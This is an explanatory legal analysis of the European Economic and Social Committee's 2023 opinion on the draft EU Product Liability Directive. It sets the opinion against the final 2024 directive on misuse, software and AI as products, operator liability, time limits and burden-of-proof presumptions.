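# The European Economic and Social Committee's opinion on the revised EU Product Liability Directive

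## From the 1985 directive to the 2024 directive, and the Committee's part in it

Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product injures people or damages their property. The European Union has had common rules on this since 1985. A new directive replaces them for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including artificial intelligence (AI), as a product. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society organisations, adopted an opinion on the draft directive on 24 January 2023. It supported the draft but asked for changes, mostly to the definitions and the order in which businesses become liable.

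Both the old law and the new one are directives, so they bind the member states rather than companies or consumers. Each state has to write the rules into its own law, a step called transposition.

### The bargain of 1985

Ordinary civil law generally requires a person seeking compensation from a stranger to prove fault, meaning that the other side was careless. This is hard to prove about a factory. The 1985 directive (Directive 85/374/EEC) dropped the requirement, creating what lawyers call no-fault liability. According to the EESC's *Revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2023), the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If a rung of a new ladder snaps and the buyer breaks an arm, she has to show that the ladder was less safe than a buyer may expect, that she broke her arm, and that the rung caused the injury. It does not matter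 how well the manufacturer ran its inspections.

In exchange, the 1985 directive limits manufacturers' liability. It gives no compensation for property damage below €500, and liability ends ten years after the product goes on the market. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its control, or that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover it (the development risk defence).

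The EESC recalls that the preamble of the 1985 directive already justified no-fault liability by the growing use of technology. (It credits the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, with this step, but the Council, where national governments sit, adopted the directive.) People could still bring claims under national law if they could prove fault. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022, EU Monitor's copy), which accompanied the Commission's draft of the new law, such claims can reach more defendants and more kinds of damage, cover services as well as goods, and often allow more time to sue.

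### Where software did not fit

Suppose a family buys a heating controller that connects to the internet. A year and a half later the manufacturer sends out an update, the boiler overheats, and a fire destroys the kitchen. The controller is clearly a product, but under the 1985 definitions it was far from clear whether the update was one too, or an app that a different company wrote to run the controller. The manufacturer could also argue that the controller was safe when it left the warehouse, which is a defence under the old rules. To prove that the update was defective and caused the fire, the family might need the source code and the device's logs, but both are on the manufacturer's servers.

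The Commission had reached much the same conclusion in a 2018 evaluation. It found the 1985 directive effective on the whole, but unclear in how it applied to software and smart devices, and hard on claimants in complex cases, among which the EU Monitor copy lists pharmaceuticals and AI-enabled products. In a public consultation that drew 291 responses, 77% of respondents agreed that technically complex products make it difficult for injured people to meet the burden of proof. The figure was 95% among consumer organisations, other non-governmental groups and members of the public, but 38% among business and industry organisations. This gap is more useful than the overall figure, which depends a good deal on who chose to respond. Most respondents wanted it made clear that software is a product, though a majority of those from industry preferred to do this through non-binding guidelines, without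 changing the law.

On 28 September 2022 the Commission published two proposals. The first, COM(2022) 495, would replace the 1985 directive and keep its no-fault liability for defective products, now including software. The second, COM(2022) 496, known as the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove a fault-based claim under national law where an AI system had caused the damage, but the Commission later withdrew it. The family with the burnt kitchen would use the first against the manufacturer. Someone harmed by an AI system without any safety defect in a product, for instance through discrimination in recruitment, would have needed the second. The Commission had considered extending no-fault liability to discrimination and breaches of privacy, but decided that other laws were better suited to them.

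### Who the Committee is and why it had a say

The EESC's members are divided into an Employers' Group, a Workers' Group and a Civil Society Organisations' Group. The Committee does not make law, but it was involved here because the Commission based its proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article covers the harmonisation of national laws in the single market and requires the legislators to consult the Committee before they act. They do not have to follow its advice, and they can proceed without it if the Committee misses a deadline they have set.

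The Committee acted before either Parliament or the Council consulted it. The record of the opinion shows a decision by its Bureau, the body that organises its work, on 20 September 2022, eight days before the Commission published the proposal. Parliament referred the proposal to the Committee on 17 October. Under the Council of the European Union's notice of 25 October, *Consultation of the European Economic and Social Committee by the Council* (2022), the Council's decision to consult would count as taken unless comments arrived by 15.00 on the following Friday.

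The opinion's reference is INT/1002, where INT denotes the Committee's section for the single market, production and consumption. The plenary adopted it on 24 January 2023 by 157 votes to none, with 2 abstentions, and the Official Journal published it on 21 April 2023 (OJ C 140, p. 34). EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2022/0302/COD* dates the opinion 25 January and the proposal 29 September, but the documents themselves bear slightly earlier dates.

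Its author, or rapporteur-general, was Emilie Prouzet. An EESC (2025) announcement places her in the Employers' Group and reports her election as president of the same single market section. Her professional background is in retail. MEDEF's *Les commissions et comités* (2025), a directory of the French employers' federation, lists her under the Fédération du Commerce et de la Distribution (FCD). According to FCD's *Le commerce et la distribution à leur juste place* (2025), FCD brings together most French retail chains and represents them before national and European authorities. Both French documents date from two years after the vote, so they indicate her career background but don't prove what post she held in January 2023. Her background is relevant to the opinion because shops are distributors under the directive, and distributors have an obvious interest in how far down the supply chain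 liability extends.

But trade unionists and consumer representatives also sit in that plenary, and no member voted against the opinion, so it would be hasty to call it a retailers' brief. All three groups may have accepted it partly because it is general, and its opening paragraphs are very general.

### The verdict

The Committee gives its overall judgement in points 1.1 to 1.5. It considers the regime relevant, especially because disputes over emerging risks increasingly end up in court. It wants legal certainty for both sides, so that claimants can get compensation more easily and manufacturers can keep innovating while knowing their liabilities and "budgeting for their risks". It accepts that the proposal meets many consumer demands, including cover for digital and psychological damage. It supports dealing with AI through no-fault liability in this proposal and fault-based liability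 in the companion proposal, and stresses that product liability should stay technologically neutral, with the same rules applying whatever technology a product uses. The Committee also calls on the legislators, and later the national authorities, to keep the balance the Commission had struck.

That last request rests on a weak argument. The Committee says that a no-fault regime aims "by definition" to restore the balance between manufacturers and potential victims. But the 1985 directive was also a no-fault regime, and the Commission had just concluded that it treated some victims badly. A no-fault regime can still be unbalanced, depending on what counts as a defect, whom the victim can sue and which defences remain available. The EU Monitor copy shows that the Commission claimed a "careful balance" between industry and consumers, and at this point the Committee mostly accepts that claim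 without testing it.

Consumer organisations had asked the Commission to reverse the burden of proof, so that manufacturers would have to show that their products were safe, and to abolish the development risk defence. The Commission refused both and instead offered claimants access to evidence and certain presumptions. The EESC reports this exchange without saying whether the refusal was right, but by asking the legislators to keep this balance, it in effect sided with the Commission.

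The point about legal certainty is better. A company can insure against a liability, or include it in the price, if it can estimate its size. This is a reason for clear definitions whether the rules are strict or lenient, and it explains why so much of the opinion is about wording. In points 1.6 and 1.7, the Committee asks for definitions in line with existing EU law and for the same obligation to be worded the same way wherever it appears.

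The Committee had little data to work with. It describes product liability claims as among the fastest-growing in the EU but gives no figures. It also observes that people usually settle very minor claims amicably, and asks the Commission for better statistics on disputes that mediators and similar services handle out of court. Without those statistics, nobody could say with much confidence how the old balance had worked for ordinary claimants.

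### From draft to law

Parliament adopted its position on 12 March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to Parltrack's *Liability for defective products*. The Council approved the same text in October, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 23 October. It appeared in the Official Journal on 18 November and entered into force on 8 December. The preamble mentions the Committee's opinion in a single line, as EU laws do when consultation is compulsory.

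The legislators did not entirely keep the balance, and several of their changes favour claimants. The 2022 proposal gave people whose injuries take years to appear 15 years to sue, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives them 25. The proposal covered only financial losses, but the final law also covers non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, where national law compensates them. The €500 threshold has gone, and negotiators also dropped the new €1,000 threshold that Parliament's committees had wanted for the loss of data. The final law gives businesses and governments two years to prepare after it enters into force, whereas the draft in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) gave them 12 months.

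The starting date then needed a correction. As first published, Article 2 applied the new rules to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Article 21 repeals the 1985 directive from 9 December but continues to apply it to products placed on the market before that date. Neither directive would have covered a product first placed on the market on 9 December itself. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union circulated a correction, *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026), which treats the mistake as an obvious error in every language version. The corrigendum appeared in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026, and Article 2 now reads "after 8 December 2026". Older summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, still give the uncorrected date.

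Courts may be applying the 1985 directive to new claims until late 2036, because a controller that reached the market on 8 December 2026 stays under that directive for its full ten-year liability period.

### Transposition

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line. Germany has done so. In February 2026 the Bundesregierung (federal government) sent parliament its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a bill it describes as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989. The Bundestag passed it in the second week of October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German law applies from 9 December and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. The courts will have to work out what kind of software defect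 supports a claim, as the news article *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) points out.

Austria is late in transposing the directive. The Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government took comments on a draft until 12 November but had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. He warns small software firms that they will be liable without fault from 9 December regardless. The warning is sensible for a firm whose app harms a customer in Germany, but liability within Austria is less certain, because under the settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Until Austria legislates, its judges can only interpret the existing Austrian statute in the light of the new directive, as far as the wording allows, and an injured person who loses out because of the delay may have to seek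 compensation from the Austrian state. For the first weeks or months, at least, a claimant in Salzburg may therefore have a harder case than one in neighbouring Bavaria, although the Committee had asked for harmonisation "to the highest degree" on the ground that accidents with products do not stop at borders.

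## What the opinion says about defectiveness, software and who is liable

Claimants anywhere in the EU have to show that the product was defective, which under the 1985 directive means that it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. The court considers what the public at large could expect, not what the particular buyer hoped for. A kitchen knife is not defective just because it cuts someone, but it may well be if the blade comes off the handle.

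The 2022 proposal kept this test in its Article 6 and gave courts a longer list of circumstances to consider, including recalls, cybersecurity requirements and the effect of other products used alongside the one in question. The 2024 directive moved the test to Article 7 and also treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. A smoke alarm that does not sound can therefore be defective even though something else started the fire.

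The Committee accepted the test as a whole. It objected to one word in Article 6(1)(b), "misuse".

### Misuse

Article 6(1)(b) of the proposal, in EU Monitor's copy, would have required courts to consider "the reasonably foreseeable use and misuse of the product". The EESC replied in point 3.2 that incorrect use cannot be a basis for assessing or proving a defect. It added that such use is irrelevant to judging the safety of products, such as toys, under EU harmonisation legislation (the common safety rules for particular kinds of product). In any event, it said, a manufacturer cannot be liable for damage caused by misuse. It cited in support the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to these rules.

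The proposal covered only misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and the authorities the Committee cites do not support excluding such misuse. The Committee's worry is still reasonable, because nobody can design a ladder that is also safe as a bridge between two roofs, and a manufacturer that had to pay for every foolish use could hardly estimate its liabilities.

The 2022 edition of the European Commission's *Blue Guide* contains the sentence the Committee relies on, that harmonisation legislation applies when people use products as intended. The same section also requires manufacturers to consider conditions of use that they can reasonably foresee, meaning use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". They must look beyond the use they had in mind and put themselves in the position of the average user. A footnote adds that the Machinery Directive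 expressly requires them to take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

Some of the section supports the Committee's reading. The Commission does not hold the manufacturer responsible if a distributor rents a professional machine tool to untrained consumers, and manufacturers need not expect users to disregard the lawful conditions of use. These points limit what counts as foreseeable, but they fall well short of a rule that misuse never matters. An out-of-date copy cannot explain the Committee's reading, because the European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2016) has nearly the same passage.

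The Guide could not have settled the matter anyway, because it is not legally binding, as the accountants' institute ICAEW points out in its notice *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022). It also does not cover the general product safety rules, which apply to consumer goods without specific EU rules of their own, such as ladders.

Toys were a poor example, because Article 10 of the Toy Safety Directive (2009/48/EC) requires them to be safe when used as intended or in a foreseeable way, bearing in mind how children behave. A two-year-old who pulls the eye off a teddy bear and swallows it is not using the bear as intended, but manufacturers can foresee that this will happen.

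The Committee presented its request as bringing the proposal into line with existing law, but on misuse it was asking for less protection than the 1985 directive already gave injured people. The directive's preamble excluded only misuse that was "not reasonable under the circumstances", so reasonable misuse already counted.

The opinion's last claim, that manufacturers cannot be liable for the results of misuse, treats two separate questions as one. The defect test concerns how safe the product should have been. Courts consider later whether the injured person was also at fault, and Article 12(2) of the proposal already allowed them to reduce or refuse compensation on that ground. The 2024 directive keeps this rule in Article 13(2). A manufacturer can therefore rely on a claimant's carelessness to reduce or avoid liability, even if the defect test takes foreseeable misuse into account.

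The legislators adopted the Committee's wording but not much of its substance. The European Parliament's two lead committees deleted "misuse" in their *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2023). The Council of the European Union had meanwhile drafted a new recital (a numbered paragraph of the preamble) in its negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023). The final law combines the two, which leaves the position close to that of 1985. Article 7(2)(b) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) mentions only "reasonably foreseeable use", but recital 31 explains that this includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the foreseeable behaviour of children.

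Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, and they cannot override articles. But Article 7 does not exclude misuse, so courts can follow recital 31 without contradicting the article, and most courts probably will.

Recital 46 describes reasonably foreseeable use with the Blue Guide's phrase about lawful and readily predictable behaviour. The recital concerns obvious malfunctions, but manufacturers will probably cite it more widely, which may cause some trouble. Suppose a teenager removes the speed limiter from an electric scooter and crashes. This is predictable, but riding the altered scooter is illegal in many places. The manufacturer would rely on recital 46 and the teenager on recital 31. The manufacturer probably has the better case, since removing a safety device is hard to call reasonable under either recital.

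### Software and systems that learn

In points 4.5 and 4.6, the Committee supports the proposal's treatment of digital technology. It says the definitions of "component", "related service" and "manufacturer" will cover apps and other software embedded in a product or connected to it. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data in a navigation system.

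The opinion is correct on this point, but it does not discuss the most important change, which is that Article 4(1) of the proposal made software a product in its own right. If software counted only as a component, a claimant would always need another product for it to be a component of. There is one for the app that runs a heating controller, but not for a diagnostic program that a patient opens in a browser. Under Article 4(1), the diagnostic program is itself the product and its developer is the manufacturer.

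Recital 13 of the 2024 directive lists AI systems among the kinds of software that count as products, whether the user stores them on a device, reaches them through the cloud or subscribes to them as a service. It also treats the provider of an AI system, as defined in the EU's AI Act, as a manufacturer. A patient injured by a defective AI diagnostic system can therefore claim against its provider without proving carelessness.

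Under recital 13, information is also not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book or mere source code. This exclusion will be hard to apply to chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the 1985 directive that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the provider would argue that the answer is only information, and the injured user would reply that the defective product is the system that produced it. The user's argument looks stronger, because recital 13 expressly includes AI systems and recognises that software can cause damage when it runs, but the text does not settle the point.

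Free and open-source software is outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, while the volunteers who wrote it are not.

The Committee also does not comment on Article 6(1)(c), which required courts to consider a product's ability to continue learning after deployment. Suppose a heating controller adapts to a household's habits and, after a cold winter, learns to run the boiler beyond its safe limit. The manufacturer might say it never programmed this behaviour. According to recital 32 of the 2024 directive, people can legitimately expect manufacturers to design software and its algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour therefore remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The final Article 7(2)(c)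 also covers products that acquire new features later, which would include features added by an ordinary update as well as those acquired through learning.

The revised rules also weaken the old defence that the product was safe when it reached the market. The Committee notes that this defence will not be available for related services. The proposal also removed it for software, for updates, and for the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, provided that these were within the manufacturer's control. The 2024 directive keeps all of these exceptions. The ones the Committee leaves out matter most to the family whose kitchen burnt down after an update.

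### Which businesses have to pay

Under Article 7 of the proposal, claimants could sue the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component. If the manufacturer was outside the EU, they could also sue the importer and the authorised representative, a firm in the EU with a written mandate to carry out certain tasks for the manufacturer. If neither existed, they could sue the fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or dispatches goods without owning them. Distributors, including shops, were liable only if they failed to name a business higher up the chain, or their own supplier, within a month of a request.

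The Committee welcomed most of this, including joint liability for the manufacturers of products and components, which consumer organisations had asked for. In point 3.3, however, it objected to Article 7(2) because it put the importer and the authorised representative on the same level. The Committee wanted a default order in which one operator is liable only if the one before it is missing, and cited the rules for harmonised products as its model.

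That model is weaker than the Committee suggests. The Committee's footnote lists, in order, a manufacturer in the EU, an importer, an authorised representative and a fulfilment service provider. Only the fulfilment service provider's role depends on there being neither an importer nor a representative, so a representative can have a role even when there is an importer. Those rules also serve another purpose, which is to give the authorities a contact in the EU. That may be enough for an inspector who wants to see a safety file, but not for an injured person who needs someone able to pay compensation.

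Suppose the heating controller came from a manufacturer outside the EU, through an importer in Rotterdam that has since become insolvent. If the representative were liable only when there was no importer, the family might have a valid claim against a company with no money. If both are liable, the family can claim the full amount from the representative.

The Committee's argument about proportion is better. An authorised representative may earn a modest fee for handling paperwork, yet it could owe the whole cost of a fire. This risk is new, because the 1985 directive made importers liable but had no equivalent rule for representatives. Article 14 of the 2024 directive lets a party that has paid compensation pursue the other liable parties under national law, but that right may not be worth much against a manufacturer on another continent. Representatives will presumably insure themselves and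 charge more. That is a real cost, but manufacturers can spread it among many customers, which an injured family cannot do with its losses.

The legislators kept both the importer and the representative liable under Article 8(1)(c) of the final law. Article 12 makes operators that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, so the claimant can recover everything from any one of them. The law gives small software firms some protection by allowing a manufacturer that uses their software as a component to agree by contract not to recover its costs from them. The injured person can still sue these firms. Parliament's committees had wanted to exempt them where another business was liable.

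Retailers are still among the last parties to be held liable. A retailer that keeps good records can usually avoid liability by naming its supplier in time when a customer asks.

### Modified products and first use

A business that substantially modifies someone else's product becomes liable as its manufacturer. The 2022 proposal left the definition of "substantial" to product safety rules. In point 5.1, the Committee asked for a definition based on the Blue Guide, under which a modified product counts as new if three conditions are met. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk, and someone must then supply the product or put it into service. *The New Blue* (2022), a note by the law firm Cooley, reports that the Guide also has a three-point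 test for software updates.

This request was sensible, because a workshop that fits a stronger motor to an electric bicycle needs to know whether it is still a repairer or has become a manufacturer. The Committee largely got what it wanted. Article 4(18) of the 2024 directive uses the Guide's first two conditions where product safety rules set no threshold, and Article 8(2) contains the third. The Committee's influence is uncertain, however, because the Council and Parliament's committees had both proposed nearly identical definitions, and either could have taken them directly from the Guide.

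The preamble defines a substantial modification more loosely than Article 4(18). Under recital 39, where the safety rules have no criteria, a modification is substantial if it changes the intended functions, affects compliance with safety requirements or changes the risk profile. The article requires both a change in the product and a change in the risk. The article should prevail, which is better for repairers.

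Under recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can itself amount to a substantial modification, and the modified product counts as reaching the market when the change happens. The manufacturer's ten-year liability period then starts again. It is unclear how anyone will date a change that took place gradually over thousands of small adjustments.

The Committee also wanted "putting into service" to mean first use by the end user, as in the Blue Guide, arguing that the date of first use determines the limitation periods. It quotes the Guide correctly here, but the definition would have mattered less than it implies, because the proposal used the term only for products not placed on the market before their first use, which can happen with lifts or machinery. For an ordinary product, the ten-year period runs from the day it reaches the market, even if the buyer doesn't use it until later.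 Parliament's committees adopted the Committee's wording, but the final Article 4(9) does not include it.

In point 3.2, the Committee also asked for the definitions of "component", "manufacturer" and "product" to be linked. The directive's final text if anything loosens the link, since its definition of a component no longer mentions the manufacturer.

### Damage and time limits

The 2024 directive covers lost data and psychological harm, as the Committee wanted, but limits both. The proposal excluded only data used exclusively for work, while the final law excludes data used even partly for work. If a defective charger burns out a laptop used for both work and private purposes, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for files she also used for work. Psychological harm must be medically recognised. The opinion mentions claims in France for the fear of developing cancer after exposure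 to a hazardous substance, but fear alone would probably not be enough under the directive.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) notes that the 1985 directive allowed member states to cap compensation. The proposal and the final law both remove this option. The Committee does not comment on the removal, which is surprising given its concern that manufacturers should be able to budget for their risks. A cap makes budgeting much easier, but it reduces compensation for victims of the largest accidents.

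The Committee reports the proposed 15-year period for injuries that are slow to appear and does not ask for a longer one. It describes the rule as applying to dangerous substances, though the proposal covered any latent personal injury. Elsewhere it names asbestos first among the products that lead to claims. Asbestos cancers often appear 30 years or more after exposure, so a 15-year period would have helped very few of those victims. The Council wanted 20 years, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Council adopts its negotiating mandate for a new EU law*, and Parliament's committees wanted 30. The final period of 25 years is still too short for many such diseases.

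### Common wording and missing statistics

The Committee's main example of inconsistent wording was the duties of online marketplaces. The proposal was already better on this point than the Committee suggested, because it referred directly to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for the conditions under which a marketplace is liable like a distributor. The 2024 directive keeps that reference and also takes its definition of a trade secret from existing law. The one-month deadline for naming a supplier remains a separate rule.

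The directive does not require the statistics on out-of-court settlements that the Committee requested. Article 19 requires member states to publish only the final judgments of appeal courts and the highest courts, whereas the proposal covered all national courts. The Commission must maintain a public database of these judgments, which was optional under the proposal. The database will help lawyers interpret the directive, but it will contain almost no information about the minor claims that interested the Committee, because claims settled out of court do not produce judgments.

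| The Committee's request | The 2024 directive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leave misuse out of the defect test (3.2) | Article 7(2)(b) drops the word; recital 31 includes reasonable misuse | Partly met |
| Put liable operators in a default order (3.3) | Importer and authorised representative are liable together, Article 8(1)(c) | Not met |
| Define substantial modification from the Blue Guide (5.1) | Article 4(18) does so where safety rules set no threshold | Largely met |
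| Define putting into service as first use by the end user (3.2) | Article 4(9) does not mention the end user | Not met |
| Link "component", "manufacturer" and "product" (3.2) | The definition of a component no longer mentions the manufacturer | Not met |
| Use the same wording for the same obligations (1.7, 4.4) | Some references to other laws; a separate one-month rule | Partly met |
| Collect statistics on out-of-court settlements (2.2) | Article 19 covers only higher-court judgments | Not met |

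## What the opinion says about the burden of proof

Even when the law treats an app as a product and makes its developer liable, an injured person can lose for lack of proof. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), lack of proof is the most common reason product liability claims fail, accounting for 53% of rejections. Some of those claims presumably failed because the product was safe, so the figure does not measure how many people missed out on compensation they deserved.

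The 2022 proposal kept the basic rule from 1985 that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Article 8 gave claimants access to the defendant's evidence, and Article 9 required courts to presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations. The Committee discusses both articles in points 4.7, 4.8 and 5.2 and broadly accepts them.

### Access to the manufacturer's evidence

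Under Article 8, as reproduced by EU Monitor, claimants must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider the defendant's trade secrets and can take steps to keep them confidential.

The EESC regards the disclosure requirement mainly as establishing at European level a right that most member states already recognise. The European Commission found disclosure rules in 23 of the 24 countries for which it had data; the exception was the Czech Republic. But the rules differ a good deal. In Sweden a claimant can request any document, whereas in Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland she has to name the specific document she wants, which is difficult if she has never seen the manufacturer's files.

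The 2024 directive doesn't remove this difference. Recital 43, in the text from the Council of the European Union, leaves it to national law to decide how specific a request must be. The directive helps claimants who receive evidence they cannot understand, because courts can require the other side to present it clearly. Under recital 42, a defendant may also have to create documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. In return, Article 9(2) gives defendants a right to evidence from the claimant, which the proposal did not include. A manufacturer might use it to request the data on the claimant's phone.

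### The three grounds the Committee left out

A presumption relieves the claimant of proving a fact unless the other side disproves it. Article 9(2) of the proposal required courts to presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required.
- The product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
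- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

The 2024 directive keeps all three presumptions in Article 10(2). Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. It also applies the presumption about safety requirements to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation.

The Committee discusses none of these grounds. In point 5.2 it writes that claimants must prove all three elements "except in two cases", meaning Articles 9(3) and 9(4). The omission is serious because the first ground makes the disclosure rule effective. Without it, a manufacturer with a damaging test report might prefer to pay a fine and withhold the report.

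In point 5.2, the opinion also plays down these rules on the grounds that the burden of proof matters only once a case is in court, after the complaint has passed some test of admissibility. But the rules also affect claims settled by negotiation, because a manufacturer's offer depends largely on what it thinks the claimant could prove before a judge. The Commission's 2018 evaluation found that direct negotiation settled 46% of claims, while 32% went through the courts.

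### Typical damage and the fear of waste

Article 9(3) required the court to presume that the defect caused the damage if the claimant had established that the product was defective and if the damage was of a kind typical of that defect. For example, if a heater has faulty wiring and a fire starts beside it, the owner does not have to prove that the wiring caused the fire.

In point 5.2.1, the EESC objects that this is like a "recognition of the potential for defects". It argues that a manufacturer that found a defect would have to recall or withdraw the whole batch, which would cause significant waste.

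Article 9(3) applies only after the claimant has established a defect, and it concerns the cause of one person's damage. It does not make other products in the same batch defective or require anybody to recall them. Duties to recall dangerous products come from product safety law.

The Committee may have had in mind a different rule, which the EU's Court of Justice set out in *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. According to In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety*, the Court held that if products in the same group or production series have a "potential defect", a court may classify any of them as defective without establishing that the particular device has the defect. The Court's reason, in the paragraphs reproduced in *Don't skip a beat*, was the "abnormal potential for damage" of such devices. The opinion doesn't cite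 the case, but the wording is clearly similar.

If the Committee based its objection on *Boston Scientific*, it attached the objection to the wrong provision, since the ruling concerns whether a product is defective, while Article 9(3) concerns the causal link. Recital 30 of the 2024 directive is much closer to the ruling. It allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as a product already proven defective, and links this to the especially high safety expectations for products such as life-sustaining medical devices.

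The facts of the case do not support the fear of waste either. Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015) reports that the company itself told doctors in 2005, ten years before the judgment, that a seal might degrade and drain the battery early, and recommended that they consider replacing the devices. The Court of Justice of the European Union then decided who should pay. Its *Acórdão nos processos apensos C-503/13 e C-504/13* (2015) requires the manufacturer to reimburse the cost of a replacement needed to restore the expected level of safety.

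Liability can encourage a manufacturer to recall a batch before more people are hurt, but this was already true under the 1985 directive. Under Recital 34 of the new directive, a recall does not in itself create a presumption that the product is defective, which removes a possible reason for delay. If the defect is in software, an update may fix it without anyone discarding the product.

### Complex cases and *Sanofi Pasteur*

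Article 9(4) contained the most contentious presumption. It applied where the court judged that technical or scientific complexity made it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both. To rely on it, claimants had to show that the product contributed to the damage, and that the product was probably defective or that its defect probably caused the damage. The defendant could contest both the difficulty and the likelihood, and could rebut this presumption, like all the others, under Article 9(5).

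The Committee says the new presumptions codify case law and relies on *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15). The case concerned a Frenchman, Mr W, who received three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. He fell ill in August 1999, doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis the following year, and he died in 2011. To argue that the vaccine caused the disease, his family pointed to the timing, his previous good health and the lack of any family history of the disease.

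French courts disagreed about whether this was enough. The Paris appeal court thought it was not, because there was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause multiple sclerosis, and 92% to 95% of people with the disease have no family history of it. Mr W's lack of a family history was therefore weak evidence that the vaccine had caused his illness.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2017) held that the 1985 directive allows a national court to find a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even where medical research neither confirms nor rules out the link. A rule that required conclusive medical proof would breach the directive, since some claimants could then never win. The timing of the illness, the lack of any history of the disease and a significant number of similar reported cases might together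 be sufficient, but the court did not decide whether the vaccine had made him ill.

According to the English press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), a defect must appear to be "the most plausible explanation" for the damage after the court has also considered the producer's evidence. National legislatures and courts may not decide in advance that certain facts always prove that a defect caused the damage. This applies even if the producer could rebut the presumption, because the producer might then have to disprove the link before the judge had looked at its evidence.

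The Committee correctly reports what evidence the Court allowed, but it goes too far in adding that the claimant ultimately needs only "factual and non-scientific elements". A claimant may be able to start with such evidence, but if the manufacturer responds with good studies, she will probably need an expert too.

Article 9(4) did more than codify this judgment. Advocate General Bobek (2017), advising the Court in the same case, distinguished factual presumptions, which a judge may draw, from legal presumptions, which a judge must draw. *Sanofi Pasteur* permits factual presumptions, but Article 9(4) created a legal one, because the court had to presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant had met the conditions. It also covered all technically complex products, whereas the judgment dealt with a vaccine.

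Article 9(4) also set a lower standard of proof. It required only that a defect be likely, while the Court required a sufficiently high degree of probability. The 2024 directive does not define "likely". If it means more likely than not, the presumption will add little in Ireland, where that is already the ordinary standard in civil cases, but it could make a large difference in Germany, where the judge normally has to be fully convinced.

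However, the proposal may have been stricter than the judgment in one respect. The W family would have had to demonstrate that the vaccine contributed to the illness, which medical research could not establish. A court might have accepted circumstantial evidence of this too, but the manufacturer could easily have objected on the basis of the proposal's wording.

The Committee does not discuss the presumption that a product is defective if it broke safety rules, which "codification" describes better. The European Commission notes that national courts had already held that they could presume a defect in such cases, and Article 9(2) made this a rule for the whole EU.

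Finally, the Committee asks that a judge assess the "probability of defect" without automatically presuming causality. Article 9(4) already required a judge's assessment, so it was less automatic than the rules the Court had rejected. But the worry about causality was reasonable, because the wording could be read as granting both presumptions to a claimant who had shown only that a defect was likely. Recital 48 of the 2024 directive separates the two presumptions. A claimant who has difficulty proving the defect must show that a defect is likely, and one who has difficulty proving the causal link must show that the defect is a likely cause.

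### An overdose after an update

Suppose an app uses AI to recommend insulin doses. The morning after an update, it tells a patient to inject 12 units before breakfast when she needs only 4. Her blood sugar drops, and she faints on the stairs and breaks her hip. The developer says she must have entered her meal incorrectly.

Under both the proposal and the 2024 directive, the patient has to prove her injury, which she can do with her hospital records. She then has to make her claim plausible, perhaps with the app's dose history and the date of the update. That entitles her to request the developer's test results, logs and any similar complaints, subject to the limits on disclosure. If the developer wrongly withholds them, the court presumes that the app was defective.

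If the developer discloses everything, the claimant can look for a breach of a safety requirement, such as missing logs that the law required. An obvious malfunction would be harder to show. A recommendation of 400 units of insulin would certainly be one, but 12 units might be right for a bigger breakfast. If she establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused her low blood sugar, because that is the typical result of too much insulin.

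The case is hardest when the files contain no clear error and nobody can explain why the system chose 12. Under Article 9(4) of the proposal, the patient would have had to demonstrate that the app contributed to her fall and that it was likely to be defective. For the second point, she might show that other users had also received unusually high recommendations since the update.

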